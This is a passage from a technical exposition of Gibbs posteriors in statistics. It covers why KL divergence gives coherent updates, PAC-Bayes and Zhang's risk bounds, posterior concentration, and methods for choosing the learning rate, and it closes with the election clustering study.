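Bissiri and Walker solve this by working out g′ at whole powers of 2, then at fractional powers, and filling in the rest by continuity. *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information* (2011) has a shorter solution. Setting φ(t) = g′(t) − g′(1) turns the equation into φ(xy) = φ(x) + φ(y), and the only continuous functions that turn products into sums in this way are multiples of the logarithm. So g′(t) = k log t + g′(1), and integrating with g(1) = 0 gives

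g(t) = k t log t + (g′(1) − k)(t − 1).

The second term contributes nothing to the divergence, because t − 1 averages to zero under the prior when ν and π both sum to one. This leaves k times KL(ν,π). The constant k must be positive, because convexity rules out negative values and k = 0 would remove the penalty. Dividing the objective by k shows that k only rescales the learning rate, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing w.

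The table shows how four f-divergences treat the example with losses of 0 and 1 seen twice.

| Penalty | g(t) | Probability of a, in turn | Probability of a, at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(ν,π) | t log t | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| KL(π,ν) | −log t | 0.841 | 0.809 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 0.958 | 0.933 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.742 | 0.750 |

The second and third penalties never push a probability to zero, and they still fail.

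The theorem doesn't assume that g is smooth. Bissiri and Walker use left and right slopes to show that coherence rules out kinks. The penalty with g(t) = |t − 1|, which is twice the total variation distance, has a kink at t = 1. With this penalty in the same example, one observation isn't enough to move the posterior off the prior. Updating on three observations one at a time therefore leaves a at 1/2, while updating on all three at once moves a to 1.

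Nicholls and colleagues adapt the proof to losses that depend on current beliefs. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) applies the result to a statistician who distrusts a posterior and looks for the nearby distribution under which a planned action would do worst. The search is the same minimisation with the sign of the loss reversed, and KL is again the only f-divergence that gives coherent updates.

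### Coherent penalties outside the class

The restriction to f-divergences does real work in this theorem. Another large family, the Bregman divergences, measures the gap between a convex function at ν and its tangent drawn at π. Use the sum of −log p over the values of θ as the convex function, which has slope −1/p in each probability. The condition at the minimum, with w = 1, becomes

1/ν(θ) = 1/π(θ) + ℓ(θ,x) − c.

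Each update adds the loss to the reciprocal of the probability and subtracts a constant. Over several updates the losses add up, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes the total constant, so batch coherence holds. In the example, the probability of a is 0.618 after one observation and 0.707 after two, whether the two arrive in turn or together.

The same thing happens with other smooth Bregman penalties whenever the minimum isn't at the edge, because the slope of the convex function at ν equals its slope at π minus the loss, up to a constant. For example, on two values, the cube-root rule from the previous section minimises expected loss plus a Bregman penalty whose convex function has the cubed log odds as its slope.

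Batch coherence alone doesn't imply that the penalty is the KL divergence. The 2012 proof also assumed that the penalty was an f-divergence, and the result is false without some such assumption. In the main text of the 2016 paper, Bissiri and colleagues write that coherent inference requires the KL divergence, and they mention the 2012 proof's assumption only later.

The paper's restriction assumption excludes this Bregman penalty. If three values have equal prior probabilities and losses of 0, 1 and 0, updating gives them probabilities of 0.366, 0.268 and 0.366. Ruling out the third value then raises the first value's probability to 0.577, whereas ruling it out before updating gives the first value 0.618.

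Restriction would be enough to select KL from the smooth, strictly convex f-divergences, without batch coherence. Under an f-divergence, r(θ) = G(c − wℓ(θ,x)), where G is the inverse of g′. Changing the loss of a third value changes c, but restriction requires r(a)/r(b) to stay the same. Only an exponential G keeps this ratio fixed, so g′ must be a logarithm. The chi-squared penalty also violates restriction, though less badly, giving 0.636 in one order and 0.625 in the other. A similar argument selects KL from the smooth Bregman penalties that apply one convex function to each probability and add the results. Someone who accepts restriction therefore has much less need to choose between the two families.

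Bissiri and Walker briefly justify starting from f-divergences by citing the information theorist Amari for two attractive properties of the class. First, the divergence is a sum of separate contributions from the values of θ. Second, merging values of θ never increases the divergence, so a coarser description can't make two distributions look further apart.

A related property gives a better reason to distrust the Bregman penalty. Suppose we split b into two values, b₁ and b₂, each with half its prior probability and the same loss of 1. This doesn't change the problem, and it doesn't change the answer under an f-divergence, because the ratios of new to old probability can stay the same. Under the Bregman penalty, however, the probability of a after one observation falls from 0.618 to 0.577. For a continuous θ, the corresponding penalty on densities would give different answers depending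 on whether we parameterize by standard deviation or variance. Most statisticians would reject the penalty for that reason alone, but this invariance is a separate requirement from batch coherence, and the argument for KL depends on it or something like it.

### The separability argument

McAlinn and Takanashi reach KL from a different requirement. They regard the Gibbs posterior as a randomised choice and ask how a person should trade expected loss against departure from a default. Their separability axiom applies to two unrelated problems, with unknowns θ₁ and θ₂, independent priors and losses that add. It requires that the best joint distribution be the product of the best distributions for the separate problems, and that the ranking of options in one problem not depend on what the person does in the other.

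From the second part they derive that the penalty must add up:

D(ν₁ × ν₂, π₁ × π₂) = D(ν₁,π₁) + D(ν₂,π₂).

If the extra penalty for moving from one option to another in the first problem depended on ν₂, then ν₂ could change which option is chosen. So the extra penalty must be the same for every ν₂, including the default π₂, where the second problem adds no penalty. With chi-squared, the extra penalty does depend on ν₂. Moving from 1/2 to 0.625 in one problem has a penalty of 0.0625, and making the same move in both problems has a penalty of 0.1289, slightly more than twice as much.

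Proposition 2 of their paper then states that KL(ν,π) is the only f-divergence with this additive property, up to a multiple. The proof in the supplement reduces additivity to an equation for g and uses "a standard functional-equation argument" to conclude that g must be t log t plus a linear term. But g(t) = −log t is also strictly convex with g(1) = 0, and it solves the equation because log(AB) = log A + log B. This g gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(π,ν). *Curvature functionals on convex bodies* (2022) explains that replacing g(t) by t g(1/t) swaps the arguments of an f-divergence, and this turns t log t into −log t. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* lists additivity over products as a standard property of KL, and the property holds for either order of the arguments. Any positive mixture of the two directions is also additive.

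Proposition 2 is therefore false as stated, but the conclusion McAlinn and Takanashi draw from it still holds. They also assume batch coherence as a separate axiom, though they never use it to derive KL. Reverse KL violates this axiom, since updating on the data in turn gives 0.841 and updating on all of it at once gives 0.809. By Theorem 2, batch coherence also excludes the mixtures.

The unused first part of the separability axiom would also repair the proof. Suppose two unrelated problems each have two equally likely values, with losses of 0 and 1. Under reverse KL with w = 1, the better value in each problem gets probability 0.707 when the problems are solved separately and 0.726 when they are solved jointly, so adding an irrelevant problem changes the answer. The joint distribution also isn't a product, since both better values occur together with probability 0.554 rather than 0.726²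 = 0.527. The best joint distribution is a product for all losses only if r turns sums of losses into products, and only an exponential does that.

Either repair makes additivity redundant. KL follows from batch coherence by Theorem 2, with no condition on unrelated problems, and it follows directly from the product requirement. Separability still gives a different motivation for KL, which may appeal to someone who handles many unrelated problems and never updates in stages.

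The argument also depends on the f-divergence assumption. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) characterises additive divergences in general, under mild conditions, and finds that they are all built from Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order α is

log ∫(dν/dπ)^α dπ / (α − 1),

which approaches KL(ν,π) as α approaches 1. Outside the f-divergences, additivity therefore leaves a whole family of candidates. With α = 1/2, the two-observation example gives 0.953 in turn and 0.920 at once.

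McAlinn and Takanashi acknowledge that if a problem doesn't split into independent parts, separability isn't a reasonable demand and KL becomes a modelling choice. Their examples include losses based on rankings, dependent time series, networks and problems with a global constraint. The clustering loss from the previous section seems to be another example, because moving one point between clusters changes the loss for every arrangement of the other points.

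A different kind of independence favours reverse KL, KL(π,ν), over the penalty behind the Gibbs posterior, KL(ν,π). *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) studies people who respond to news by moving to the closest belief that fits it. One of its axioms requires that qualitative news, such as "A is at least as likely as B", leave beliefs about everything other than A and B unchanged. Within a standard one-parameter family of divergences, only reverse KL has this property, and adding an axiom of scale invariance singles it out more generally. For example, if A, B and C start with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the news is that A is at least as likely as B, minimising KL(π,ν) moves A and B to 0.3 each and leaves C at 0.4. Minimising KL(ν,π) moves A and B to 0.293 each and raises C to 0.414. It preserves the ratios between the probabilities of unaffected events, but not the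 probabilities themselves.

### Departing from KL on purpose

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, accept that penalties other than the Kullback-Leibler divergence break batch coherence, but recommend them anyway when the prior is poor. Their Rule of Three treats a posterior as the result of three separate choices: a loss, a divergence from the prior, and a set of distributions to search. On this view, a statistician with a bad model should change the loss, one with a bad prior should change the divergence, and one short of computing power should search a smaller set.

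Knoblauch and colleagues' main example is a neural network with a prior on its weights. The usual prior, chosen mostly for convenience, gives every weight an independent standard normal distribution. They point out that this contradicts what people know about networks. The prior has a single peak, even though many different settings of the weights work equally well, and it ignores how good weights in one layer depend on those in the next. It also has a lot of influence, because a network often has more weights than there are observations.

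A different penalty can let the data largely override the prior. Suppose a carelessly chosen prior assigns probability 0.001 to a, and the loss on the data is 5 units lower for a than for b. With w = 1, the Gibbs posterior probability of a is 0.129, whereas the Rényi penalty with α = 1/2 gives 0.815.

Raising the learning rate w to 1.68 would also bring the Gibbs posterior to 0.815. But with an even prior, the same learning rate would give a probability of 0.9998, compared with 0.978 under the Rényi penalty. Knoblauch and colleagues want both robustness to a bad prior and enough remaining uncertainty, but raising w increases the first and reduces the second.

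The drawback of the Rényi penalty is that the result depends on how the data arrive. If the 5 units of loss come as five observations of 1 unit each, updating on them in turn brings a to 0.988, whereas a single update brings it to 0.815. The Gibbs posterior gives 0.129 either way. Knoblauch and colleagues give up coherence because of poor priors, but a poor prior doesn't by itself make 0.988 and 0.815 equally good answers to the same question. Their position is easier to accept when the analyst processes a fixed data set once, as people usually do when they train a network, and never has to compare the two results.

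Robustness has another drawback, since the penalty applies equally to careless and well-founded priors. If 0.001 is the measured frequency of a rare disease, raising the probability to 0.815 on the same evidence would be a serious mistake.

Knoblauch and colleagues warn against bounded alternatives, including total variation and the alpha divergences they consider. With a bounded divergence, even a distribution concentrated on a single point receives a limited penalty, so the posterior can collapse onto the best-fitting value. *Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) restates the Rule of Three but still lists alpha divergences among the robust choices. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022) uses the Rényi divergence with α = 0.5 for a network that grades eye disease, on the grounds that the network's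 standard normal prior was chosen for convenience.

It also matters whether the statistician replaces the divergence in the penalty or the divergence from the exact posterior. Under KL, variational inference minimises both the objective and the divergence from the exact posterior, but under other penalties, minimising one generally does not minimise the other.

Knoblauch and colleagues compared the two procedures on 100 simulated observations from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with means 0 and 2 in one version. The labels of the two groups are interchangeable, so the exact posterior has two peaks, one for each labelling. The researchers searched only among independent normal distributions, which have a single peak. When they penalised a Rényi divergence from the prior, the peak landed near one of the two correct answers. Minimising a Rényi divergence from the exact posterior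 instead put the peak between the two, at parameter values that fit worse than those nearby, and the predictions missed the two groups. Although this is only one simple model, the second procedure clearly failed because a single broad peak can cover both correct answers only if it is centred between them.

A statistician who knows what is wrong with the prior can more simply change the prior and keep KL. Replacing 0.001 with 0.03 in the example above would give the Gibbs posterior a probability of 0.82 for a, with no loss of coherence. For neural networks, Knoblauch and colleagues reply that better priors exist but take a lot of computation, so most people keep using the default.

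## Zhang's route: guarantees on future loss

The coherence arguments concern how successive updates fit together. They don't show that a value of θ with high posterior probability will do well on new data, which is the question Zhang studied. Suppose x consists of n independent observations from F₀, and someone chooses a distribution ν after seeing x, then draws θ from it. The expected loss of this draw on a new observation is ∫R dν, and the problem is to determine how large it can be.

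The average loss on the old data is a poor guide to future loss, because ν depends on those data. If 100 classifiers all guess at random on 20 cases, the luckiest will probably make only four or five errors, but it will be wrong half the time on new cases. Zhang's inequality bounds how misleading the old data can be in terms of the KL divergence of ν from the prior.

### The inequality in two steps

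By the variational identity, the objective never falls below −log Z. Writing −h for wℓ, this means that any function h of θ satisfies

∫h dν − KL(ν,π) ≤ log ∫exp(h) dπ for every ν.

Now choose h so that, for each fixed θ, exp(h(θ)) has an average of 1 over possible data sets. With independent observations and an additive loss, the average of exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} is the n-th power of E exp{−wℓ(θ,X)}, where X is a single observation. So define the annealed risk

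M(θ) = −(1/w) log E exp{−wℓ(θ,X)}

and set h(θ) = wnM(θ) − wℓ(θ,x).

The second step is to exponentiate both sides and average over data sets. The right-hand side becomes an average over data sets of an average over the prior. Because the prior doesn't depend on the data, we can exchange the two and average over data sets first, which gives 1 for every θ. Therefore

**E exp{wn∫M dν − w∫ℓ(θ,x) dν − KL(ν,π)} ≤ 1.**

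This is the information exponential inequality. It holds however ν depends on the data, because the first step removed ν from the right-hand side.

Zhang published two versions of this guarantee in 2006. The one in the density estimation paper has two extra constants, α and β, and a correction term that vanishes when both equal 1. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) restates the other version, given above. The extra constants matter mainly for models with a fixed number of parameters, where setting both to 1 gives a rate of (log n)/n instead of 1/n.

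### Minimising the bound

The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so the exponent in Zhang's inequality can't have a positive average. Rearranging gives

E∫M dν ≤ E[w∫ℓ(θ,x) dν + KL(ν,π)] / (wn).

The expression in square brackets is the objective that the Gibbs posterior minimises, so the Gibbs posterior also minimises the bound. Zhang's information risk minimisation, which the density estimation paper calls information complexity minimisation, is designed to do this. In *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, Grünwald and Mehta (2016) present the bound as one that holds for any estimator and is smallest for the Gibbs posterior.

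The left-hand side contains M, which is never larger than the risk R and can be much smaller. If a decision loses 1,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, its risk is 1, but its annealed risk at w = 1 is only about 0.001. To get a guarantee about R, we need a limit on how much the loss varies. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives R(θ) ≤ M(θ) + w/8. Banerjee and Montúfar also cover unbounded losses with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², for which wσ²/2 replaces w/8.

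### One hundred hypotheses

Suppose there are 100 hypotheses, a uniform prior, 1,000 observations and a loss between 0 and 1. Let θ* be the hypothesis with the lowest risk. The Gibbs posterior's objective is no larger than that of a point mass at θ*, whose KL divergence from the prior is log 100 and whose average loss on the data has expected value R(θ*). The expected excess risk of the Gibbs posterior, meaning its risk minus R(θ*), is therefore at most

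w/8 + log(100)/(1000w).

| w | w/8 | log(100)/(1000w) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| 0.19 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.130 |

The best w is √(8 log(100)/1000), or about 0.19. The best w falls as n grows, which conflicts with the fixed w of coherent updating. The resulting bound shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The prior affects the bound through log(1/π(θ*)). At w = 0.19, the bound would be 0.028 if the prior had given θ* a probability of 1/2, and 0.072 if it had given 1/10,000. Zhang describes this as accepting slower convergence in some places in exchange for more accuracy where the prior is large. The guarantee still holds under a bad prior, but it is weaker.

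For a continuous θ, a point mass has an infinite KL divergence from the prior, so we compare the Gibbs posterior with the prior restricted to a small interval around the target. For example, we can use the absolute loss to estimate the median of data between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. An interval extending 0.01 on each side of the median has a prior probability of 0.02, provided it fits between 0 and 1. The prior restricted to this interval has a KL divergence of log 50 from the full prior, and its average risk is at most 0.005 above the median's. At w = 0.19, the bound is again about 0.05.

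### PAC-Bayes bounds

Zhang's inequality also gives guarantees that hold with high probability. By Markov's inequality, the exponent exceeds log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

∫R dν ≤ (1/n)∫ℓ(θ,x) dν + [KL(ν,π) + log(1/δ)]/(wn) + w/8

for every ν at once. Researchers call results like this PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The statistician can compute the whole right-hand side. Suppose that with n = 1,000 and w = 0.19, a posterior has an average loss of 0.10 on the data and a KL divergence of 3 from the prior. With 95% confidence, its risk is at most 0.155.

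McAllester proved an early bound of this type in 1999. As Wang and Yang state it, the amount added to the average loss is

√{[KL(ν,π) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8]/(2n − 1)}.

In the same example this gives 0.225, which is looser, but there is no w to choose. Catoni's bound, from *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), is tighter when every loss is 0 or 1. The annealed risk is then an exact function of the risk, M = −(1/w) log{1 − (1 − e^(−w))R}, and inverting this function replaces the w/8 term and lowers the example's bound to 0.142. Catoni also used a prior in the inequality that depends on F₀, which is allowed as long as the prior doesn't depend on the data. A prior proportional to π(θ) exp{−βR(θ)} favours values of θ with low risk, so the posterior is closer to it than to π. Nobody can compute this prior, but it is useful in proofs.

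The statistician must fix w before seeing the data. Banerjee and Montúfar point out two published bounds that are optimised over w without correcting for this. Trying ten values and keeping the best requires replacing δ with δ/10, which adds log 10 to the numerator and raises the bound of 0.155 by about 0.012.

### Exponential weighting

Gibbs posteriors also appear in sequential prediction, without any assumption about where the data come from. A forecaster has 100 experts and in each round follows one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−w × the expert's total loss so far). These probabilities are a Gibbs posterior with a uniform prior, updated after each round.

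If ν holds the current probabilities and ℓ the losses in the next round, the update multiplies the normalising constant Z by ∫exp(−wℓ) dν. By Hoeffding's inequality, this factor is at most exp(−w∫ℓ dν + w²/8). After n rounds, Z is therefore at most exp(−wL + nw²/8), where L is the forecaster's total expected loss. But Z is also at least π(θ) exp{−wL(θ)} for each expert θ with total loss L(θ). Comparing the two gives

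L ≤ L(θ) + log(1/π(θ))/w + nw/8.

Over 1,000 rounds with w = 0.19, the forecaster loses at most 48 more than the best expert, or 0.048 per round, even if an adversary chooses the losses. If the data are independent draws from F₀, choosing a round at random and using that round's probabilities gives an expected excess risk of at most 0.048.

*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) reaches the same order, √((log d)/n) for d hypotheses, by analysing mirror descent, an optimisation method. It also cites a bound by Alquier for the Gibbs posterior that avoids the log d. Alquier compares the posterior with the best distribution within a fixed KL divergence of a reference distribution, so the bound works even with infinitely many hypotheses.

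### What a bound justifies

Someone who only wants low future loss can use these results without treating the prior or the posterior as a belief. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, describe this as the usual view in machine learning, where the Gibbs posterior is an algorithm for producing values of θ with low risk. Sampling from the Gibbs posterior can also be easier than finding the θ that minimizes loss on the data.

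The Gibbs posterior minimises an upper bound on the risk, so another method could have a lower risk. Martin and Syring are therefore generous in calling it minimax optimal on the basis of Zhang's result. In the example with 100 hypotheses, picking the hypothesis with the lowest loss on the data has the same guarantee of 0.048, because a point mass on that hypothesis also has a KL divergence of log 100 from the prior, and its loss on the data is no higher than that of θ*. In 2005, Zhang proved lower bounds that apply to every estimator and match the upper bounds for various problems. Those results show that the upper bounds are hard to improve on, but they don't show that the Gibbs posterior is the only good estimator.

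Minimising a bound on future loss also doesn't turn a distribution into a belief, which is what Bissiri, Holmes and Walker wanted. Suppose classifiers A and B both err on 10% of cases, each errs alone on about another 20%, and B's risk is higher than A's by one in a million. After 1,000 cases, the difference in their error counts has a standard deviation of 20, and at w = 0.19 a difference of 20 gives odds of about 45 to 1, or a probability of 98%. The odds favour B in about half of all data sets. Choosing B adds only one in a million to the risk, so the guarantee is easily met, but nobody should be 98% sure that B is better.

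Martin and Syring do want the posterior to express uncertainty about the target. They don't find coherence a compelling enough reason to use a Gibbs posterior, and they judge it by how reliable its inferences are over repeated data sets. The first check is whether the posterior concentrates on the target as data accumulate.

### Conditions for concentration

The 1/√n rate is pessimistic when one hypothesis is clearly best. If one of the 100 classifiers never errs, its annealed risk is zero. For losses of 0 or 1, M is at least R(1 − e^(−w))/w, so Zhang's inequality then limits the posterior's expected error rate to log(100)/{1000(1 − e^(−w))}, which is 0.007 at w = 1. This bound falls like 1/n with w held fixed.

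The improvement is possible because the variance of the loss goes to zero along with the risk. The general requirement, called a Bernstein condition, is that the variance of ℓ(θ,X) − ℓ(θ*,X) is at most a constant times the excess risk. For A and B above, the constant would have to be about 400,000, which is too large to help with 1,000 cases.

Syring and Martin proved concentration in 2023 under a related condition. As Wang and Yang state it, there must be a K > 0 such that, for every θ,

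E exp{−w[ℓ(θ,X) − ℓ(θ*,X)]} ≤ exp{−Kw[R(θ) − R(θ*)]}.

Over n independent observations, the values with excess risk above ε then have a total unnormalised weight of at most exp(−Kwnε) on average. The posterior concentrates if the prior gives enough probability to values near θ* to outweigh this. With d parameters and a risk that is quadratic near its minimum, the prior probability of an excess risk below ε is roughly ε^(d/2). Balancing this probability against the exponential bound gives an excess risk of order d(log n)/n, and so a distance from θ* of order √((log n)/n) when d is fixed.

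For the squared loss and normal data with variance σ², the condition holds with K = 1 − 2wσ², so it requires w < 1/(2σ²). Setting w equal to that bound reproduces ordinary Bayes with the correct variance. But under a flat prior the Gibbs posterior is normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/(2wn), so it concentrates for every fixed w. The condition is therefore sufficient for concentration but far from necessary. It also fails at every w for data with finite variance but heavy tails, although the sample mean still converges to the true mean and the posterior concentrates there.

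In more complicated models, the choice between w = 1 and w < 1 can matter. Zhang's *Learning Bounds for a Generalized Family of Bayesian Posterior Distributions* shows that with a suitable learning rate, convergence depends only on the prior near the true distribution, whereas the ordinary posterior can fail to concentrate if the prior is badly arranged elsewhere. Zhang's 2006 density estimation paper gives an example designed for a method that picks the most probable distribution. The true distribution is uniform on a very large set of points and has prior probability 1/4. The rest of the prior is divided equally among 2ⁿ false distributions, each uniform on a random half of the points.

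Each false distribution covers all n observations with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one of them does. Its likelihood is then 2ⁿ times that of the truth, and Bayes's rule makes it three times as probable as the truth. This happens in about 63% of data sets, however large n is. With w = 1/2, the posterior odds are only 3 × 2^(−n/2), or 0.003 for 20 observations. The example is artificial, since the list of false distributions has to grow with the sample size, but it shows why a guarantee for w = 1 needs extra conditions on the prior, while the bound at w = 1/2 does not. As *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) explains, the annealed excess risk under the log loss at w = 1/2 is a Rényi divergence, which bounds the Hellinger distance between the true and estimated densities.

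### Singular models

In an overparameterised model, many parameter values can give the same predictions. Such models are singular, and counting their parameters overstates how hard they are to learn. Suppose the prediction is abx, the truth is ab = 0, and the prior is uniform on a and b between −1 and 1. The prior probability that a²b² is below 0.0001 is about 0.056. For a regular model with excess risk a² + b², the prior probability that the excess risk is below 0.0001 is about 0.00008. The singular model has far more prior probability near the optimum, so its posterior can concentrate there while diverging less from the prior.

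Wang and Yang measure this with a number λ from algebraic geometry, the real log canonical threshold. The prior probability of an excess risk below ε shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, and in a singular model it can be much smaller (1/2 instead of 1 for the product ab). They assume independent data and a two-sided version of the Bernstein condition, with a variance constant L. If w is small enough, the posterior's average excess risk is, with high probability, at most of order

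λ(log n)/(wn).

For squared-error regression with predictions bounded by 1 and noise variance 1, the formula gives L = 36, and the theorem covers only w below 0.056. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary Bayes with normal errors, which corresponds to w = 0.5.

One application is filling in a matrix from noisy entries. For a 1,000 × 20 matrix of true rank 2, fitted as a product of two matrices with inner dimension H = 10, λ is 1,090, while half the number of parameters is 5,100. But the bound also includes a remainder of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, where d₁ and d₂ are the sides of the matrix. In this example H²(d₁ + d₂) is 102,000, while λ log n is only about 15,000 even with a million observations. The smaller λ improves the bound's dependence on n, but at realistic sample sizes the remainder may well dominate. For ReLU neural networks that can represent the true function exactly,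 Wang and Yang bound λ by half the number of parameters in the smallest network that does so, however large the fitted network is.

### Dependent data and infinite-dimensional spaces

Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, drops several assumptions of earlier results. The data can be dependent, the loss needn't be additive, θ can be a probability distribution, and the risk needn't attain its minimum. The learning rate may also shrink, provided wn grows faster than log n.

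The theorem still needs two main conditions. The loss on the data mustn't fall too far below its limiting value except on sets of θ with very small prior probability, and the prior must give at least about exp(−bwnε) to values within ε of the best achievable limit, for some constant b. The posterior probability that the excess is above a constant multiple of ε then goes to zero with probability one. Any rate ε works if it meets these conditions and shrinks more slowly than 1/(wn). If w falls like 1/√n, as in the bound for 100 hypotheses, ε must again shrink at least slightly more slowly than 1/√n. Mildner also proves that if the prior probability near the optimum shrinks too fast, the posterior probability of that region goes to zero.

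In Mildner's main example, θ is a distribution on a compact space of dimension d, with a Dirichlet process prior, a standard prior over distributions. The loss is the Wasserstein distance from θ to the observed frequencies, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The rate is the slower of two terms. One is the speed at which the observed frequencies approach the truth, which can be very slow for dependent data. The other is

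(log(wn)/(wn))^(1/(d+1)).

With w = 1 and n = 1,000, the second term is 0.08 in one dimension and 0.29 in three, ignoring constants. The result covers binary sequences in which zeros always come in runs of even length, so no fixed number of past symbols is enough to predict the next one. An earlier theorem by Shalizi seemed to give similarly general rates for ordinary Bayes, but Mildner found a counterexample.

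A posterior can concentrate on the target and still have the wrong width. In the squared-loss example, the posterior's standard deviation matches the standard error of the mean, σ/√n, only when w = 1/(2σ²). If w is a hundred times larger, the posterior still concentrates on the target, but its intervals are one-tenth as wide as they should be.

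## Choosing the learning rate

A likelihood determines the learning rate because it already specifies how variable the data are. For example, raising a normal density with variance σ² to the power w and normalizing it gives a normal density with variance σ²/w. Changing w therefore changes the assumed variance, so someone who believes the original model has to use w = 1.

Martin and Syring point out in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* that multiplying a loss by a positive constant leaves the target unchanged, so defining the target doesn't determine the loss's scale. The data also carry no direct information about the learning rate w, they add, so the statistician can't simply give w a prior and update it.

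The width of every interval depends on w. Let θ̂ be the value with the smallest summed loss, and let J be the curvature of the risk at the target, meaning its second derivative. Near θ̂, the summed loss on n observations is roughly a constant plus nJ(θ − θ̂)²/2. With enough data to make the prior unimportant, the Gibbs posterior is then approximately normal with mean θ̂ and variance

1/(wnJ).

Changing w barely moves the centre, but quadrupling it halves the length of every interval.

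### The proposals of 2016

Bissiri and colleagues offered several ways to set w and didn't recommend one over the others. Their unit-information rule balances the loss against the prior before any data arrive. If θ₀ is the most probable value under the prior, log{π(θ₀)/π(θ)} measures how much the prior counts against θ. The rule chooses w so that this quantity and the scaled loss on one observation have the same expected value:

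w E[ℓ(θ,x)] = E[log{π(θ₀)/π(θ)}].

With an N(0,τ²) prior, the logarithm is θ²/(2τ²). Since θ² averages τ², the right-hand side is 1/2 for any τ. If x has mean θ and variance σ², the expected squared loss is σ², so the rule gives w = 1/(2σ²). This is also the value that gives intervals for the mean the right length.

The agreement depends on the normal prior. With a Laplace prior centred at zero, the logarithm is |θ| divided by the prior's scale, which averages 1 instead of 1/2. The rule then gives w = 1/σ², and the posterior variance is half what it should be. With a flat prior on a bounded range, the right-hand side and w are both zero, and Bissiri and colleagues advise against using the rule there. The rule also needs a joint distribution for θ and x. If there is none, they suggest leaving out each observation in turn, fitting θ to the rest, and averaging the losses on the omitted observations.

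Another proposal is hierarchical and treats w as a second unknown. If the loss is never negative, exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} is largest at w = 0, so something has to favour larger values. Bissiri and colleagues use a joint posterior proportional to w^ξ exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} π(θ,w), and suggest that choosing ξ is less critical than choosing w. For the squared loss, it is just as critical. With flat priors on θ and w, averaging over w leaves a posterior for θ proportional to

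{s² + (θ − x̄)²}^(−ξ−1),

where x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the data. The sample size has dropped out. At ξ = 1, the posterior standard deviation is s, whether there are ten observations or ten million. The posterior narrows at the usual rate only if ξ grows in proportion to n, and ξ = n/2 reproduces the normal likelihood with an unknown variance.

The statistician can also choose w so that the posterior gives a classical 95% confidence interval a probability of 95%, or imagine a data set and judge how far it should shift the odds between two values. For a mean, Bissiri and colleagues suggest imagining data whose confidence interval just touches zero. At the 95% level, the summed squared loss at zero then exceeds the loss at x̄ by 3.84σ². With w = 1/(2σ²), such data multiply the odds of x̄ against zero by 6.8. Many people would probably guess a larger number for a result at the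 edge of significance. A guess of 20 gives w = 0.78/σ², and the posterior's 95% intervals then cover the mean only 88% of the time.

The last proposal sets the learning rate w by judging how many observations the prior is worth. A prior proportional to exp{−λℓ(θ,μ)} has the same form as the weight from one observation μ with learning rate λ. If the statistician thinks the prior is worth m observations, each real observation should have w = λ/m. For an N(μ,τ²) prior and squared loss, λ is 1/(2τ²), so a prior worth four observations gives w = 1/(8τ²). But to judge what the prior is worth, the statistician needs some idea of how variable the observations are. If their variance is σ², the prior is worth σ²/τ² observations, and w is again 1/(2σ²).

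### The election study

Bissiri and colleagues used elicited odds when they clustered Republican vote shares from 16 southern states and 18 elections, with a sum of squared distances as the loss. The loss is about 79,800 when all 288 vote shares are in a single block, with one group of states and one period.

To set w, they compared this single block S with an imagined division S′ and asked how strongly a given reduction in loss should favour S′. Under a uniform prior, the odds of S against S′ after seeing the data are

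R = exp{−w[ℓ(S,x) − ℓ(S′,x)]},

and solving for w gives

w = −log R / [ℓ(S,x) − ℓ(S′,x)].

They chose the reduction using the F-distribution, which statisticians use to judge whether groups differ by more than chance. Randomly splitting the 288 values into three groups reduces the loss by at least 4.7%, or about 3,780, only about once in a thousand tries. They judged that such a reduction should leave the single block with odds of 1 to 100, so w is log(100)/3,780, or 0.0012.

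The formula printed in the paper multiplies −log R by the loss where the algebra divides. Multiplying would make w about 18,000, while dividing gives the reported value of 0.0012. For a reduction that happens once in a hundred tries, the paper reports w = 0.0036, but division gives 0.0018. The paper describes w as "quite stable" across the two choices, but even a change from 0.0012 to 0.0018 matters because w multiplies loss differences in the thousands.

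They ran a Markov chain of 100,000 steps for each number of groups and periods. The most probable arrangement had three groups and three periods, with the breaks between periods late in the series. The groups resembled those Hartigan found in the same data in 1972. The posterior also showed considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong together, which Hartigan's method couldn't represent.

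The choice of three groups is less secure than it looks. All twelve log probabilities in the paper's table equal the log prior minus the logarithm of the average loss, to within rounding, but the Gibbs formula subtracts w times the loss. With three periods, going from three groups to four reduces the average loss from 23,600 to 20,200. At w = 0.0012, this adds 4.1 to the log odds for four groups, and the prior on the number of groups subtracts 0.3. Sixteen states can also be sorted into four groups in 24 times as many ways as into three, which subtracts roughly another 3.2 if the prior weights every sorting equally. Three and four groups are then close to tied at w = 0.0012, and four is favoured by more than ten to one at w = 0.0018.

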